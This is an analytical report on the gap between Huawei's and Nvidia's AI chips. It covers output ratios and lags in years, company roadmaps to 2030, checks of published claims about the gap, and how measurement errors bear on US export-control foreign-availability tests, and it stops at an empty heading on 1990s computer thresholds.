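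Estimates of Nvidia's past output give a similar date. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and the stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year, which implies that about 1.3 million H100e were added in 2023. If Nvidia made 60% to 70% of that, it produced 0.8 to 0.9 million in 2023, the same as Huawei in 2026, so the lag is three years. Statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggest a slightly shorter lag. McGuire reports him as saying that Nvidia would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If nearly all of the 2024 chips belonged to the H100's generation, Nvidia made at most about 2.3 million H100e that year. If output was growing sixfold a year, it would have passed 0.88 million about six months earlier.

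The lag in yearly output is therefore two and a half to three years. Somala and Bye estimate around four years, which is close to what the formula gives using the recent growth rate for the whole period.

Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, errors in the ratio change it only slightly. Estimates of the output gap range from 17-fold, using the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favour Huawei, to 52-fold, after the largest discount for utilisation. The same step-by-step calculation converts these to lags of 2.6 and 3.2 years. An analyst who is unsure about Huawei's output can still be fairly confident of the lag, though using the wrong growth rate can shift it by more than a year.

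### How long catching up would take

A lag of three years doesn't mean that Huawei will match Nvidia in three years. By then Huawei might reach Nvidia's present output, but Nvidia will have moved on. The time needed to draw level depends on how much faster the follower grows than the leader:

years to catch up = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(follower's growth factor ÷ leader's growth factor)

If the follower grows no faster than the leader, it never catches up. Huawei's output rose from about 0.56 million H100e in 2025 to 0.88 million in 2026, a factor of 1.6. Nvidia's rose from about 10 million to 23 million, a factor of 2.3, if its Blackwell chips count as 2.5 H100e each. The gap therefore grew from about 18-fold to 26-fold in a year.

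| Huawei's yearly growth | Nvidia's yearly growth | Gap after one year | Years until Huawei catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (as in 2026) | 2.3-fold (as in 2026) | 37-fold | Never |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 26-fold | Never |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 22-fold | 18 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 16-fold | 7 |
| 4-fold | 2-fold | 13-fold | 5 |

Small changes in either growth rate move the catch-up date by many years, so a forecast of that date is much less certain than an estimate of the present lag. To catch up by 2030, Huawei would have to grow 5.6-fold a year while Nvidia grew 2.5-fold.

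The ratio narrows when the follower grows faster than the leader is growing now, while the lag shortens when the follower grows faster than the leader did at the follower's size. Huawei took all of 2026 to grow from 0.56 to 0.88 million H100e. Nvidia had made the same increase in about three months, when it was growing sixfold a year, so Huawei's lag lengthened by about nine months in 2026.

The lag can lengthen even while the ratio falls. Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM alone will rise from about 0.12 million H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028, while Nvidia's rises from 23 million to nearly 100 million. The ratio would fall from almost 200 to about 100. But Huawei would take two years to grow eightfold, which Nvidia did in about 14 months if its output also grew sixfold a year in 2022. On that assumption, the lag would grow from about four years to nearly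 five. If both growth rates continued beyond 2028, Huawei would catch up in about 2042, but such extrapolations are worth little.

Epoch AI also estimated an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts two million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100e, about a seventh of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nvidia's output passed through that range between 2025 and 2026, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind.

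### A steady lag with a widening ratio

The same distinction explains how Epoch AI can expect Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's while the performance ratio rises from about 7 to 17.5. When the lag is four years, the ratio equals the leader's improvement over the past four years. That is 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, if the leader improved 1.6-fold a year, and 2⁴, or 16, if it improved twofold a year. The ratio therefore grows whenever the leader's improvement speeds up, even if the lag stays constant.

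Nvidia's improvement has come in jumps. The TPP of its best chip stayed the same from the H100 in 2022 until the B200 in 2024. Rubin performs about 35,000 trillion FP4 operations per second, 2.6 times as many as the B300, which increases Nvidia's lead over the Ascend 950 by the same factor.

Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 will be about four years behind at release, and so will the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, which it matches with the B200 of late 2024. Huawei can therefore be described as holding steady at four years behind or, by the ratio, as falling further behind. The lag is better for estimating when Chinese buyers will get hardware like today's American hardware. The ratio is better for comparing what the two sides can do in the same year, which matters more when their AI developers compete directly.

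### The company roadmaps to 2030

The 17.5-fold figure is based on the Ascend 950 still being Huawei's best chip in 2027. That matched the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025, which had the Ascend 960 due in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two versions and moved up the release of both. The 960DT, for training and generating answers, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

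The 960PR's planned speed also changed. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives the 960DT 4,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, twice the 950's rate and the same as in the 2025 plan. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's FP4 rate is double what was expected, which implies about 8,000 trillion. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) supports this figure, describing clusters of 15,488 chips that reach 120 million trillion operations per second, or about 7,700 trillion per chip.

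The comparison below uses Huawei's new dates. The figures for Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia has reportedly delayed to 2028, are Epoch AI's middle estimates.

| Date | Huawei's chip | FP4 rate (trillion per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Nvidia's chip | Nvidia's lead at FP4 | Nvidia's lead in bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 4.0 | Rubin | 17.5 | 5.5 |
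| Early 2027 | Ascend 960DT | 4,000 | 9.6 | Rubin | 8.8 | 2.3 |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Ascend 960PR | about 8,000 | – | Rubin | 4.4 | – |
| 2028 | Ascend 970, 2025 plan | 8,000 | 14.4 | Rubin Ultra | 4.8 | 2.2 |

If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the 17.5-fold gap will last a few months and then halve. The lead in 2028 could be smaller still. Somala and Bye, writing after the new roadmap came out, say that Huawei is aiming for a sevenfold gain over two generations, up from the fourfold gain implied by the 2025 plan. If that refers to FP4, the 970 would reach about 14,000 trillion operations per second, and Rubin Ultra would be 2.7 times as fast. Epoch AI thinks Rubin Ultra's own speed could be anywhere from one to two times Rubin's.

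The faster schedule shortens the lag by less than the ratios suggest. At 8 bits the 960DT performs 2,000 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the H100's rate, so in early 2027 Huawei will reach Nvidia's 2022 level. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports a memory bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second. That is a fifth above the B200's, so on memory the chip is only about two years behind.

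The 960PR would come close to the B200 at FP4 less than three years after the B200 came out, and more than a year earlier than Epoch AI had expected. But Somala and Bye explain that Huawei gets much of the improvement by redesigning the chip for numbers with few bits, so work that needs 8 or 16 bits may gain much less. They still expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

Nvidia also plans to widen its lead again. Its Feynman generation, which Epoch AI expects in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI puts the combined density at over 500 MTr/mm², against 137 for the process that SMIC will probably use for Huawei's 970. TSMC's N5 process offered the same density as SMIC's, and Nvidia's first AI chip on the N5 family was the H100 of 2022. Judged by when AI chips reach the same density, SMIC would then be about six years behind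 TSMC. Huawei plans to double performance again with the 980 in 2029, but its first AI chip with stacked logic isn't due until 2030.

### How much weight a roadmap deserves

Huawei's Ascend 950PR arrived in the first quarter of 2026, as scheduled, but the card it came on is 22% slower at FP4 than planned, based on the rate in TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. A similar shortfall in the 960DT would raise Rubin's lead from 8.8 to 11 times. One chip is too little evidence for a standard discount on Huawei's planned speeds, but it shows that release dates and speeds need to be checked separately.

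The dates on a roadmap can also refer to different events. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that the 960DT will be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter of 2027, but the large systems Huawei is building around the 960 go on sale only in the third and fourth quarters, according to a Chinese news report on the announcement. An analyst who counts a chip only when customers can buy it in volume would keep the 950 as Huawei's best chip for part of 2027, so the 17.5-fold gap would last longer.

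Nvidia's roadmap is not firm either. Besides the delay to Rubin Ultra, Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is considering as little as 192 GB of memory for the chip, down from the 1 TB in early reports. Analysts who based the 2028 comparison on Nvidia's original plans would have overstated the lead.

System-level promises deserve less trust than chip specifications because they are harder to check. 李 reports Huawei's claim that its new interconnect raises the utilisation of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, a 1.75-fold gain. 杨 reports a 2.75-fold gain from a Huawei simulation of a same-sized cluster. The two may start from different baselines, but neither is a measurement of a working cluster. Reports of the September event also differ on how many 960s one linked system will hold: Shilov gives 15,488, while Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, gives a maximum of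 4,096. Peddie warned that some of the figures still needed a datasheet.

Huawei's claims about its chips could be biased in either direction. The company wants customers to commit to its chips, so it has a reason to promise a lot. But Cooter mentions suggestions that it has played down the power of its individual chips to avoid further American restrictions.

A roadmap also contains no production figures, and volume has been Huawei's larger problem. Shilov reports that Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because demand in China exceeded supply. Huawei's total computing output depends on how many chips it can make as well as how fast each one is. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI believes Huawei is shipping. With a fixed supply of HBM, Huawei could make only a third as many 960DTs, so its total FP4 output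 would fall by a third even though each chip was twice as fast.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output can now be checked, though only against an estimate. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than one million Ascends in 2026, and that Chinese HBM alone would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI now estimates the 2026 total at 1.5 million.

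| Memory in the chip | Patel and colleagues' forecast, without more foreign HBM | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 250,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | None | 510,000 |
| Slower memory | None | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000 to 300,000 | 1,500,000 |

The forecast was nearly right about Chinese HBM, but partly because two errors cancelled out. Patel and colleagues expected two million Chinese stacks and chips that used eight each. Epoch AI's estimate implies only about 1.2 million stacks, because the 950DT uses four. The forecast and the estimate are also not fully independent, since Epoch AI's model uses SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of HBM wafers that China's largest memory maker starts.

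Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower memory, an option that Patel and colleagues considered and dismissed as unsuitable for leading models and for serving users on a large scale. Huawei designed a chip for prefill, where slow memory is less of a problem. Their other large error was expecting the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that more than a quarter of Huawei's share was still unused at the start of 2026, not counting smuggled memory, which made the stockpile last longer.

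Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025. This was wrong for the total but right for chips with HBM. Huawei made about 805,000 of those in 2025 and 750,000 in 2026, and their combined computing power fell from about 0.56 to 0.49 million H100e. The prediction correctly identified HBM as the bottleneck, but it wrongly assumed that Huawei would keep designing products that needed HBM despite the shortage.

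Huawei's reported plans also did not reflect the change. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* described a plan for 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Epoch AI estimates 430,000 910Cs, but its total of 1.5 million chips would contain about three million dies. McGuire's middle scenario, from December 2025, had 500,000 910Cs and 500,000 950s, which was close to Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C but about half its estimate for the 950.

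Forecasts of SMIC's processes have been more accurate than the forecasts of chip performance based on them. McGuire expected Huawei's AI chips not to improve markedly in the coming years, because export controls kept SMIC at 7 nm. SMIC's process has improved only a little, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's 960 to use the same process as the 950. But the 960 is due to double the 950's performance, mostly through more silicon in each package and a different design. McGuire also expected Huawei to have no chip more powerful than Nvidia's H200 until the end of 2027, but the 960DT would slightly exceed the H200's TPP three quarters earlier.

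In its 2025 commentary, the AI Futures Project forecast that Huawei's supply of advanced wafers would be limited to what it could smuggle from TSMC, and that China might not make significant numbers of its own chips until the early 2030s. The wafer forecast was wrong, since by 2026 Huawei was making more than a million Ascend 950s a year on SMIC's wafers. Whether the chip forecast was also wrong depends on what counts as significant, because those Ascends make up only about 1.5% of the world's output of computing power for the year.

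### How an error in the gap changes an AI forecast

The AI Futures Project's scenario uses estimates of AI hardware to forecast how far China will lag in AI. It gives the United States 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and assumes that these shares stay about the same through 2027. China's pooled national project then has 10% of the world total and the leading American company 15% to 20%, which leaves China three to six months behind in AI through 2028.

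Calculating the lag from the compute shares gives almost the same result. The leading American project has 1.5 to 2 times as much computing power as the Chinese one. McGuire reports that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a ratio of 1.5 equals a lag of ln(1.5) ÷ ln(4.2) = 0.28 years, or about three months, and a ratio of 2 equals a lag of about six months.

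If China's share is really 5%, a third of the assumed figure, the pooled project would have 3.3% of the world's computing power, and the American leader would have 4.5 to 6 times as much. The lag would then be 13 to 15 months. A threefold error in the hardware estimate therefore adds about nine months to the lag, which is more than the whole lag in the original forecast.

An error of this size is plausible. China would have about 3.4 million H100e inside its borders at the end of 2026, or about 6% of the world's 53 to 58 million. Counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise the share, but a national project might not be able to use them. The assumption of constant shares also looks doubtful, because the lead of the five largest American owners over China grew from about eightfold to 12- to 14-fold in 2026.

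The same error has a larger effect on the estimate of when a Chinese developer could run a particular training job. A run of 10²⁸ operations, lasting 90 days at 30% utilisation, needs about 4.3 million H100e. The estimates below apply the scenario's shares to a world total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and 55 million a year later, and ignore the time needed to pool the chips.

| Assumption about the Chinese project | Its computing power at the end of 2026 | When it could start the run |
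|---|---|---|
| 10% of the world total | 5.5 million H100e | October 2026 |
| 3.3%, growing as fast as the world total | 1.8 million | November 2027 |
| 3.3%, growing 1.8-fold a year after 2026 | 1.8 million | Mid-2028 |

The delay in years from the threefold error is ln(3) divided by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor of the project's own computing power. If that power grows as fast as the world total, 2.75-fold a year, the delay is 13 months. China's domestic stock grew only about 1.8-fold in 2026, and if the project's computing power grows at that rate from the end of the year, the delay is about 20 months.

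A developer could also start without waiting for more chips. With a third of the chips, it could begin the same run in October 2026 and let it take 270 days instead of 90, finishing six months later than planned. But very long runs tie up chips that researchers need for experiments, and the model's design may be out of date by the end. Better training methods also reduce the delay. If each year they halved the number of operations required, a project whose chip supply grew 1.8-fold a year would need about 10 months to make up a threefold shortfall.

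The assumption that China pools its chips affects the forecast more than the threefold error in hardware does. If the leading Chinese project had only the roughly 1% that the AI Futures Project attributes to DeepSeek, an American company with 15% to 20% would have 15 to 20 times as much. At 4.2-fold annual growth, that is a lag of about two years. Whether China pools its chips depends on decisions by the Chinese government and the companies that own them, so better chip counts can't settle this part of the forecast.

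## Checking a published claim about the gap

Most people hear about the gap through a single sentence in the news, such as "China is two years behind in chips". The speaker usually doesn't say what was measured, so the reader has to work out which measure, if any, would make the sentence true.

### Six questions to ask

1. What is behind? It could be a manufacturing process, a chip, a year's output, the computing power in use, or a chipmaking machine. In 2026 the lags for these run from about two years to about twenty.
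2. Which dates does the lag connect? A lag counted from a chip's release is shorter than the same lag counted to today, and a prototype comes years before volume production.
3. Behind whom? Nvidia's newest chip, the chip it sells in volume and the weakened version it made for China give very different gaps.
4. Whose figures are they? The first person to publish a number often described it more narrowly than the people who repeated it.
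5. What does the speaker want? An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it shows in which direction the speaker would be tempted to err.
6. What is the range? A claim without one may be a guess.

### Claims that China is close behind

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave two versions of his estimate in June 2025. Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* (2025) quotes him as putting Nvidia "one-and-a-half or two years ahead" of Huawei. In a Bloomberg interview that The Japan Times carried, he put China at most two years behind the United States in semiconductor design. The first compares two companies, and the second compares two countries on one stage of chipmaking.

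To test a claim about design alone, an analyst has to remove the factory's contribution. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2024 both use 7 nm dies. The A100 has about 6 TPP per square millimetre and the 910C about 9. The H100 of 2022 has about 19, or roughly 13 after adjusting for its process, which prints transistors about 1.5 times as densely. Huawei's 2024 design therefore falls between Nvidia's designs of 2020 and 2022, two to four years behind at release. Sacks's figure is at the favourable end of that range, and only if the lag is measured at the 910C's release rather than on the day he spoke. The figure also fits the 910C's memory bandwidth, which nearly equals the H100's. It can't be true of Chinese factories, because in mid-2025 SMIC's newest process on sale had about the density that TSMC had reached nearly seven years earlier.

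Sacks's number does fit the gap in total computing power, which he wasn't talking about. At the end of 2025 American companies owned about eight times as much AI computing power as China had inside its borders. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, that ratio equals a lag of about 1.7 years. But about half of China's stock consisted of imported or smuggled chips, so the match isn't evidence about Huawei.

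Sacks wanted to keep the leading chips out of China but sell freely to other countries, and he warned that Huawei would otherwise take those markets. That warning is more urgent if the American lead is small.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's CEO, made the best-known claim that the gap is small. King and Hordern (2025), in *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*, quote him as saying on 30 April 2025: "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." He gave no number and didn't say what he was comparing, and moments earlier he had said that China was "not behind." He was asking for looser export rules at the time.

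Blablová and Rahman tested Huang's remark as a claim about hardware and found that Nvidia's best chip was about three times as fast as Huawei's. The remark could be true of linked systems, since Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has a higher total rating than an Nvidia rack, but not of production, because Nvidia made about 18 times as much computing power as Huawei that year.

By June 2025 Huang was describing Nvidia's technology as "a generation ahead" of Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*. Nvidia's generations have come about two years apart, and the article presents Huang's view as matching Sacks's estimate. The match adds little support for the estimate, because Huang was lobbying the administration over chip sales around then and Sacks may have taken the figure from Nvidia.

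Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* reports a different claim that Huang made in 2026, that China has "all the chips they need". This claim is about supply, and the evidence is against it. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China as US export controls* (2026), a reprinted Associated Press article, quotes an industry analyst who also found that demand exceeded supply. The article also gives a reason for Nvidia's concern, a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026.

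The same article reports that analysts consider the Ascend 950 series "by some measures" roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. Those measures must be memory capacity and bandwidth, because the 950DT has 144 GB of memory to the H200's 141 GB and five-sixths of the H200's memory bandwidth, but only half its arithmetic speed. When the article appeared in June 2026, the version Huawei was selling in volume was the 950PR, which has a third of the H200's memory bandwidth.

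### Huawei's own statements

Huawei's executives have made bolder claims about the company's systems than about its single chips. Ren Zhengfei, the founder and chief executive, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that "our single chip is still behind the U.S. by a generation", according to CGTN (2025). He added that Huawei made up the difference with mathematics and clusters. Like Huang's "generation", Ren's could be true of the 910C's memory bandwidth, but not of SMIC's process.

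Ren had reasons to sound modest in public. Tom's Hardware's *'Our single chips still lag behind the US by a generation'* (2025) notes that the interview ran on the newspaper's front page and that Ren accused Washington of exaggerating Huawei's achievements. American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks at the time, and the interviewer had asked about American action against Ascend chips.

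Three months later, Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech he gave as one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated that mainland China would lag in process nodes "for a relatively long time". He also announced that the Atlas 950 system would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Rubin rack that Nvidia planned for 2026. That is true of the systems' rated totals, but Huawei's individual chips are much weaker. Xu said the Atlas would have 56.8 times as many chips, a figure that compares its 8,192 packages with the Nvidia rack's 144 dies. The rack has 72 packages, so the correct multiple is about 114. If 114 times as many packages deliver only 6.7 times the computing power, each Nvidia package is about 17 times as fast as each of Huawei's. That is close to the 17.5-fold gap that Epoch AI calculates for 2027, so Huawei's claim to lead in systems and the estimate that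 it trails badly in chips come from the same specifications.

Xu expected the Atlas 950 to remain the world's most powerful system of its kind for years, but he compared it only with Nvidia's, which also helped his claim. Google already linked 9,216 of its own AI chips, although through a different kind of network.

### Claims of a long lag

In March 2026 a headline described Chinese chip industry leaders as admitting that the country lags five to ten years in data-centre chips. The estimate came from one person, Lee Haiming of Chongqing Xinlian Microelectronics, speaking on an investment panel at a Shanghai trade fair. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* (2026) took the remark from a report by the trade newspaper DigiTimes. Lee was talking about automotive and data-centre semiconductors, and data centres use many kinds of chip besides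 AI chips.

The lower half of Lee's range matches the lag on two measures. SMIC's process was then five to six years behind TSMC's, and the Ascend 950's arithmetic speed was four to six years behind Nvidia's. The range overstates the lag in memory bandwidth and yearly output. Lee's company, a state-owned foundry, was still building its plant for automotive chips, so a long lag strengthened its case for investment.

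The claim that China is 10 to 15 years behind in lithography comes from a prediction by ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, though it is often credited to analysts. Tom's Hardware recast his prediction as a description of the present. ASML still sells older machines to China, so it has reason to argue that the existing ban works well enough.

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* criticizes such claims as too vague and shows how much the estimated lag depends on the event chosen. The chip analyst Dylan Patel predicted that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. ASML had machines fitting that description from 2006 to 2019, so his prediction implies a lag of anywhere from 11 to 24 years.

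The forecast uses two methods. One matches China's 2025 prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008 and adds the 12 to 14 years that passed before TSMC sold 5 nm chips made with EUV, which gives 2037 to 2039. The other starts from the beginning of China's own effort, either 2015 or 2021, and adds the 23 years that the world industry needed, which gives 2038 to 2044. TSMC reached the same milestone in 2020, so the forecast lag is 17 to 24 years. China could beat these dates because it knows which approaches worked for ASML and can buy or salvage foreign parts, but its suppliers have far less experience than ASML's had.

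The Next Web reports that UBS based its comparison of China with the ASML of 2004 on patents for light sources and lasers. The year 2004 was 22 years ago, but only 15 years before ASML's mass production of EUV machines. Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years could therefore be right for the first products if Chinese EUV chips go on sale between about 2029 and 2034. The gap is longer than that for the machines as they stand, and much shorter for the chips that SMIC makes on imported equipment.

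Announcements from China have the opposite slant. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed projects must show results and that publicity about prototypes attracts funding. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought China might also be trying to persuade Washington that its restrictions are useless. He recalled that an earlier Chinese lithography machine attracted attention some years ago, but he had not heard of any factory using it in mass production.

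### The methods side by side

The table compares China with the United States and its suppliers at the end of 2026. The last column shows whether the usual form of the measure makes the gap look too small or too large.

| Measure | Leader ÷ China | Lag in years | Main source of error | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the newest process | 2.0 | 6 to 7 | Which TSMC process counts as the match | Too small: leaves out cost, yield and power |
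| Best chip, arithmetic speed | 6.75 (B300) or 17.5 (Rubin) | 4 to 6 | Choice of Nvidia chip and precision | Too large for work that memory limits |
| Best chip, memory bandwidth | 2.0 (B300) or 5.5 (Rubin) | 2 to 4 | The 950DT sold in volume only late in the year | Too small: most Ascends have less |
| One chip on real work | About 3 for answering users, 8 to 10 for training | No reliable figure | No independent tests on equal terms | Too small in Huawei's own tests |
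| Largest linked system | Below 1 (Huawei ahead) | None | Ratings ignore congestion in the network | Too small: buyers can add Nvidia racks |
| Chips made in the year | 3.9 | None | Huawei's supply of memory | Too small: Huawei's chips are slower |
| Computing power made in the year | 26 (17 to 52) | 2.5 to 3 | Huawei's supply of memory, software losses | Too small: Huawei's chips lose more to software |
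| Computing power installed | 12 to 14 | About 2 | Smuggled chips | Too large: leaves out chips rented abroad |
| EUV machines | No Chinese product | 17 to 22 | Which event counts | Either way |

The formula for the lag in output also gives the lag in installed computing power. Five American companies owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025.

Transistor density has a ratio of only 2 but a lag of six to seven years, while yearly output has a ratio of 26 but a lag of three years at most. A speaker can therefore use correct figures to make the gap look large, by quoting the ratio for output and the lag for density, or small, by quoting the ratio for density and the lag for output.

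### Why an average doesn't help

The average lag depends on which rows of the table are included. The midpoints of all six lags average about six and a half years, but just under four years if EUV machines are left out.

The measures also overlap. Density affects a chip's speed, which affects total output, so an average would count density several times. It would also mix measures that matter for different decisions. A Chinese company that wants to train a model next year gains nothing from knowing that China's lithography machines are 20 years behind if it can use chips printed on Dutch ones. Reporting each result separately, with its own range, lets readers use the ones relevant to their decision.

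### Finding the input that matters most

An estimate such as the 26-fold gap in output depends on many inputs, but only a few are worth debating. An analyst can find them by varying each input across its plausible range, with the others held fixed, and seeing how much the estimate changes.

| Input changed | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2.8 |
| Huawei makes half or twice the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs in its reported plan | 33 or 18 | 2.9 or 2.6 |
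| Huawei got 70% or 90% of the foreign memory stockpile, instead of 80% | 29 or 23 | 2.9 or 2.7 |
| No Ascends contain Chinese-made HBM | 30 | 2.9 |
| Smuggled memory cost $30 per GB instead of $15, in both 2025 and 2026 | 29 | 2.9 |
| The 910C counts at its 8-bit speed | 32 | 2.9 |
| Huawei's chips do half as much useful work as their ratings suggest | 52 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia's past output grew 2.5-fold or sixfold a year throughout | 26 | 3.6 or 1.8 |

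The range for the 950PR is wide because Huawei shipped about twice as many chips in 2025 as an early report of its plans had suggested.

The ratio depends most on how much useful work Huawei's chips do, and next on the number of 950PRs. Doubling the assumed price of smuggled memory changes it by only about a tenth. The growth rate assumed for Nvidia affects the lag more than all the uncertainty about Huawei does. An analyst with a week should therefore look for tests of Ascend chips on real work if the answer is a ratio, and for Nvidia's sales history if it is in years.

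Changing one input at a time misses errors that move together, so an assumption used in several steps should be changed in all of them at once. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages survive assembly, and uses that figure both to estimate how much stockpiled HBM remains and to convert all HBM into finished chips. If the true share is lower, Huawei used up more of its stockpile in earlier years and also gets fewer chips from what is left.

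### Counting sources instead of reports

In July 2026 several outlets reported that China had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines. Euronext (2026) carried a news report that gave figures of five machines for that year and 20 for 2027. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) named the first customers and reported that ASML's share price fell more than 7%. Both relied on one article in The Information, a technology news site, which cited two people familiar with the programme. Neither person would name the manufacturer. The fall in the share price shows that investors took the story seriously, but it isn't independent evidence for the claim because they had read the same article.

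ChinaTechNews contrasted the news with the AI Futures Project's forecast, published a month earlier, that Chinese machines would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The two don't conflict yet, because the news was about first deliveries and the forecast is about large-scale commercial use of machines that can make 7 nm chips. Five machines is a small start, given that ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. The forecast will look doubtful if SMIC is making 7 nm chips in quantity on Chinese machines by about 2030.

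Estimates of chip output have a less visible common source in SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses its counts of memory wafers for both Nvidia's and Huawei's output, so both sides of the nearly 200-fold gap on Chinese memory depend on one firm. If SemiAnalysis overstated every memory maker's wafers by the same proportion, the ratio wouldn't change. If it overstated only the Chinese ones, the true gap would be wider. McGuire also cites SemiAnalysis, and ChinaTalk took its count of Huawei's chips from Epoch AI. Rough agreement among all four is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent estimates.

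A different kind of evidence is a better check on an estimate than another estimate of the same kind. Teardowns, trade statistics and ChinaTalk's demand-side calculation start from different facts than the production estimates, so each could have contradicted them.

### Whether public debate needs one number

Some people would object that only specialists can use any of this. Voters and legislators will not read a table with nine rows, and if analysts refuse to give one figure, the public debate will rely on phrases like "right behind us". This is a reasonable objection. A single number is also easy to check later, while a careful set of separate results can be hard to prove wrong.

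The best single measure is McGuire's choice, the computing power made in a year. But the gap in computing power in use was only about fivefold at the end of 2025, and someone who hears only "26 times" will probably assume that Chinese developers have one twenty-sixth of the computing power of American developers. The single number also doesn't show what causes the gap, which matters because a shortage of memory would end at a different time from a shortage of fine lithography.

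Converting the gap to years makes it easier to remember, but "three years behind" sounds like a prediction that the country will catch up in three years. It is safer to give a ratio, along with what it measures, the year and the likely range. All of this fits in one sentence, such as "In 2026 Nvidia made about 26 times as much AI computing power as Huawei, and the true figure is probably between 17 and 52."

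## How measurement errors mislead export-control decisions

A mistaken measurement of the gap does the most harm when a government bases an export rule on it. For such decisions, American law includes a test of "foreign availability", meaning whether buyers could get a similar product from another country.

### Foreign availability

In the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4813*, enacted in 2018, Congress told the Commerce Department to set up a process for judging whether a foreign item is "comparable in quality" to a controlled American one and available in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* for the same law explains that controls one country applies alone to widely available items are generally less effective. The previous law went further after 1988, letting the government keep a unilateral national security control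 only where it had found no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991).

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four conditions for foreign availability: the item must be obtainable in practice, come from a source outside the United States, match the American item in quality, and exist in sufficient quantity. Quality includes function, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. A company asking for a ruling should submit evidence such as specifications, the foreign maker's production or sales, and an estimate of demand. If the Commerce Secretary finds foreign availability, the department lifts the control or approves the sale, unless the President overrides the finding on national security grounds.

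Comparing each side's best chips measures only their quality, not how many each side can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth, so an official might call the two comparable and overlook that Huawei made only about 430,000 910Cs in 2026 and couldn't meet demand even in China.

Whether a country has enough chips depends on whose needs are counted. For a country such as China, BIS defines a sufficient quantity as the amount that meets its military needs. China's armed forces could presumably take what they need from Huawei's 1.5 million chips before any company does, so China might already have a sufficient quantity. But the AI chip controls have a wider purpose, which Morrison Foerster describes as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for leading AI models, for civilian as well as military use.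 By that standard, 1.5 million chips is far too few. Two officials with the same production figures could therefore reach opposite findings.

The procedure may not apply to AI chips, because it covers only items controlled for national security, and BIS placed its licence policy for these chips under regional stability. BIS also uses a looser test in its rule on supplies for supercomputers and chip factories, which allows case-by-case review if an uncontrolled foreign item "performs the same function". Under that wording, a slow Chinese machine that exists in tiny numbers would seem to qualify.

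### Computer thresholds in the 1990s

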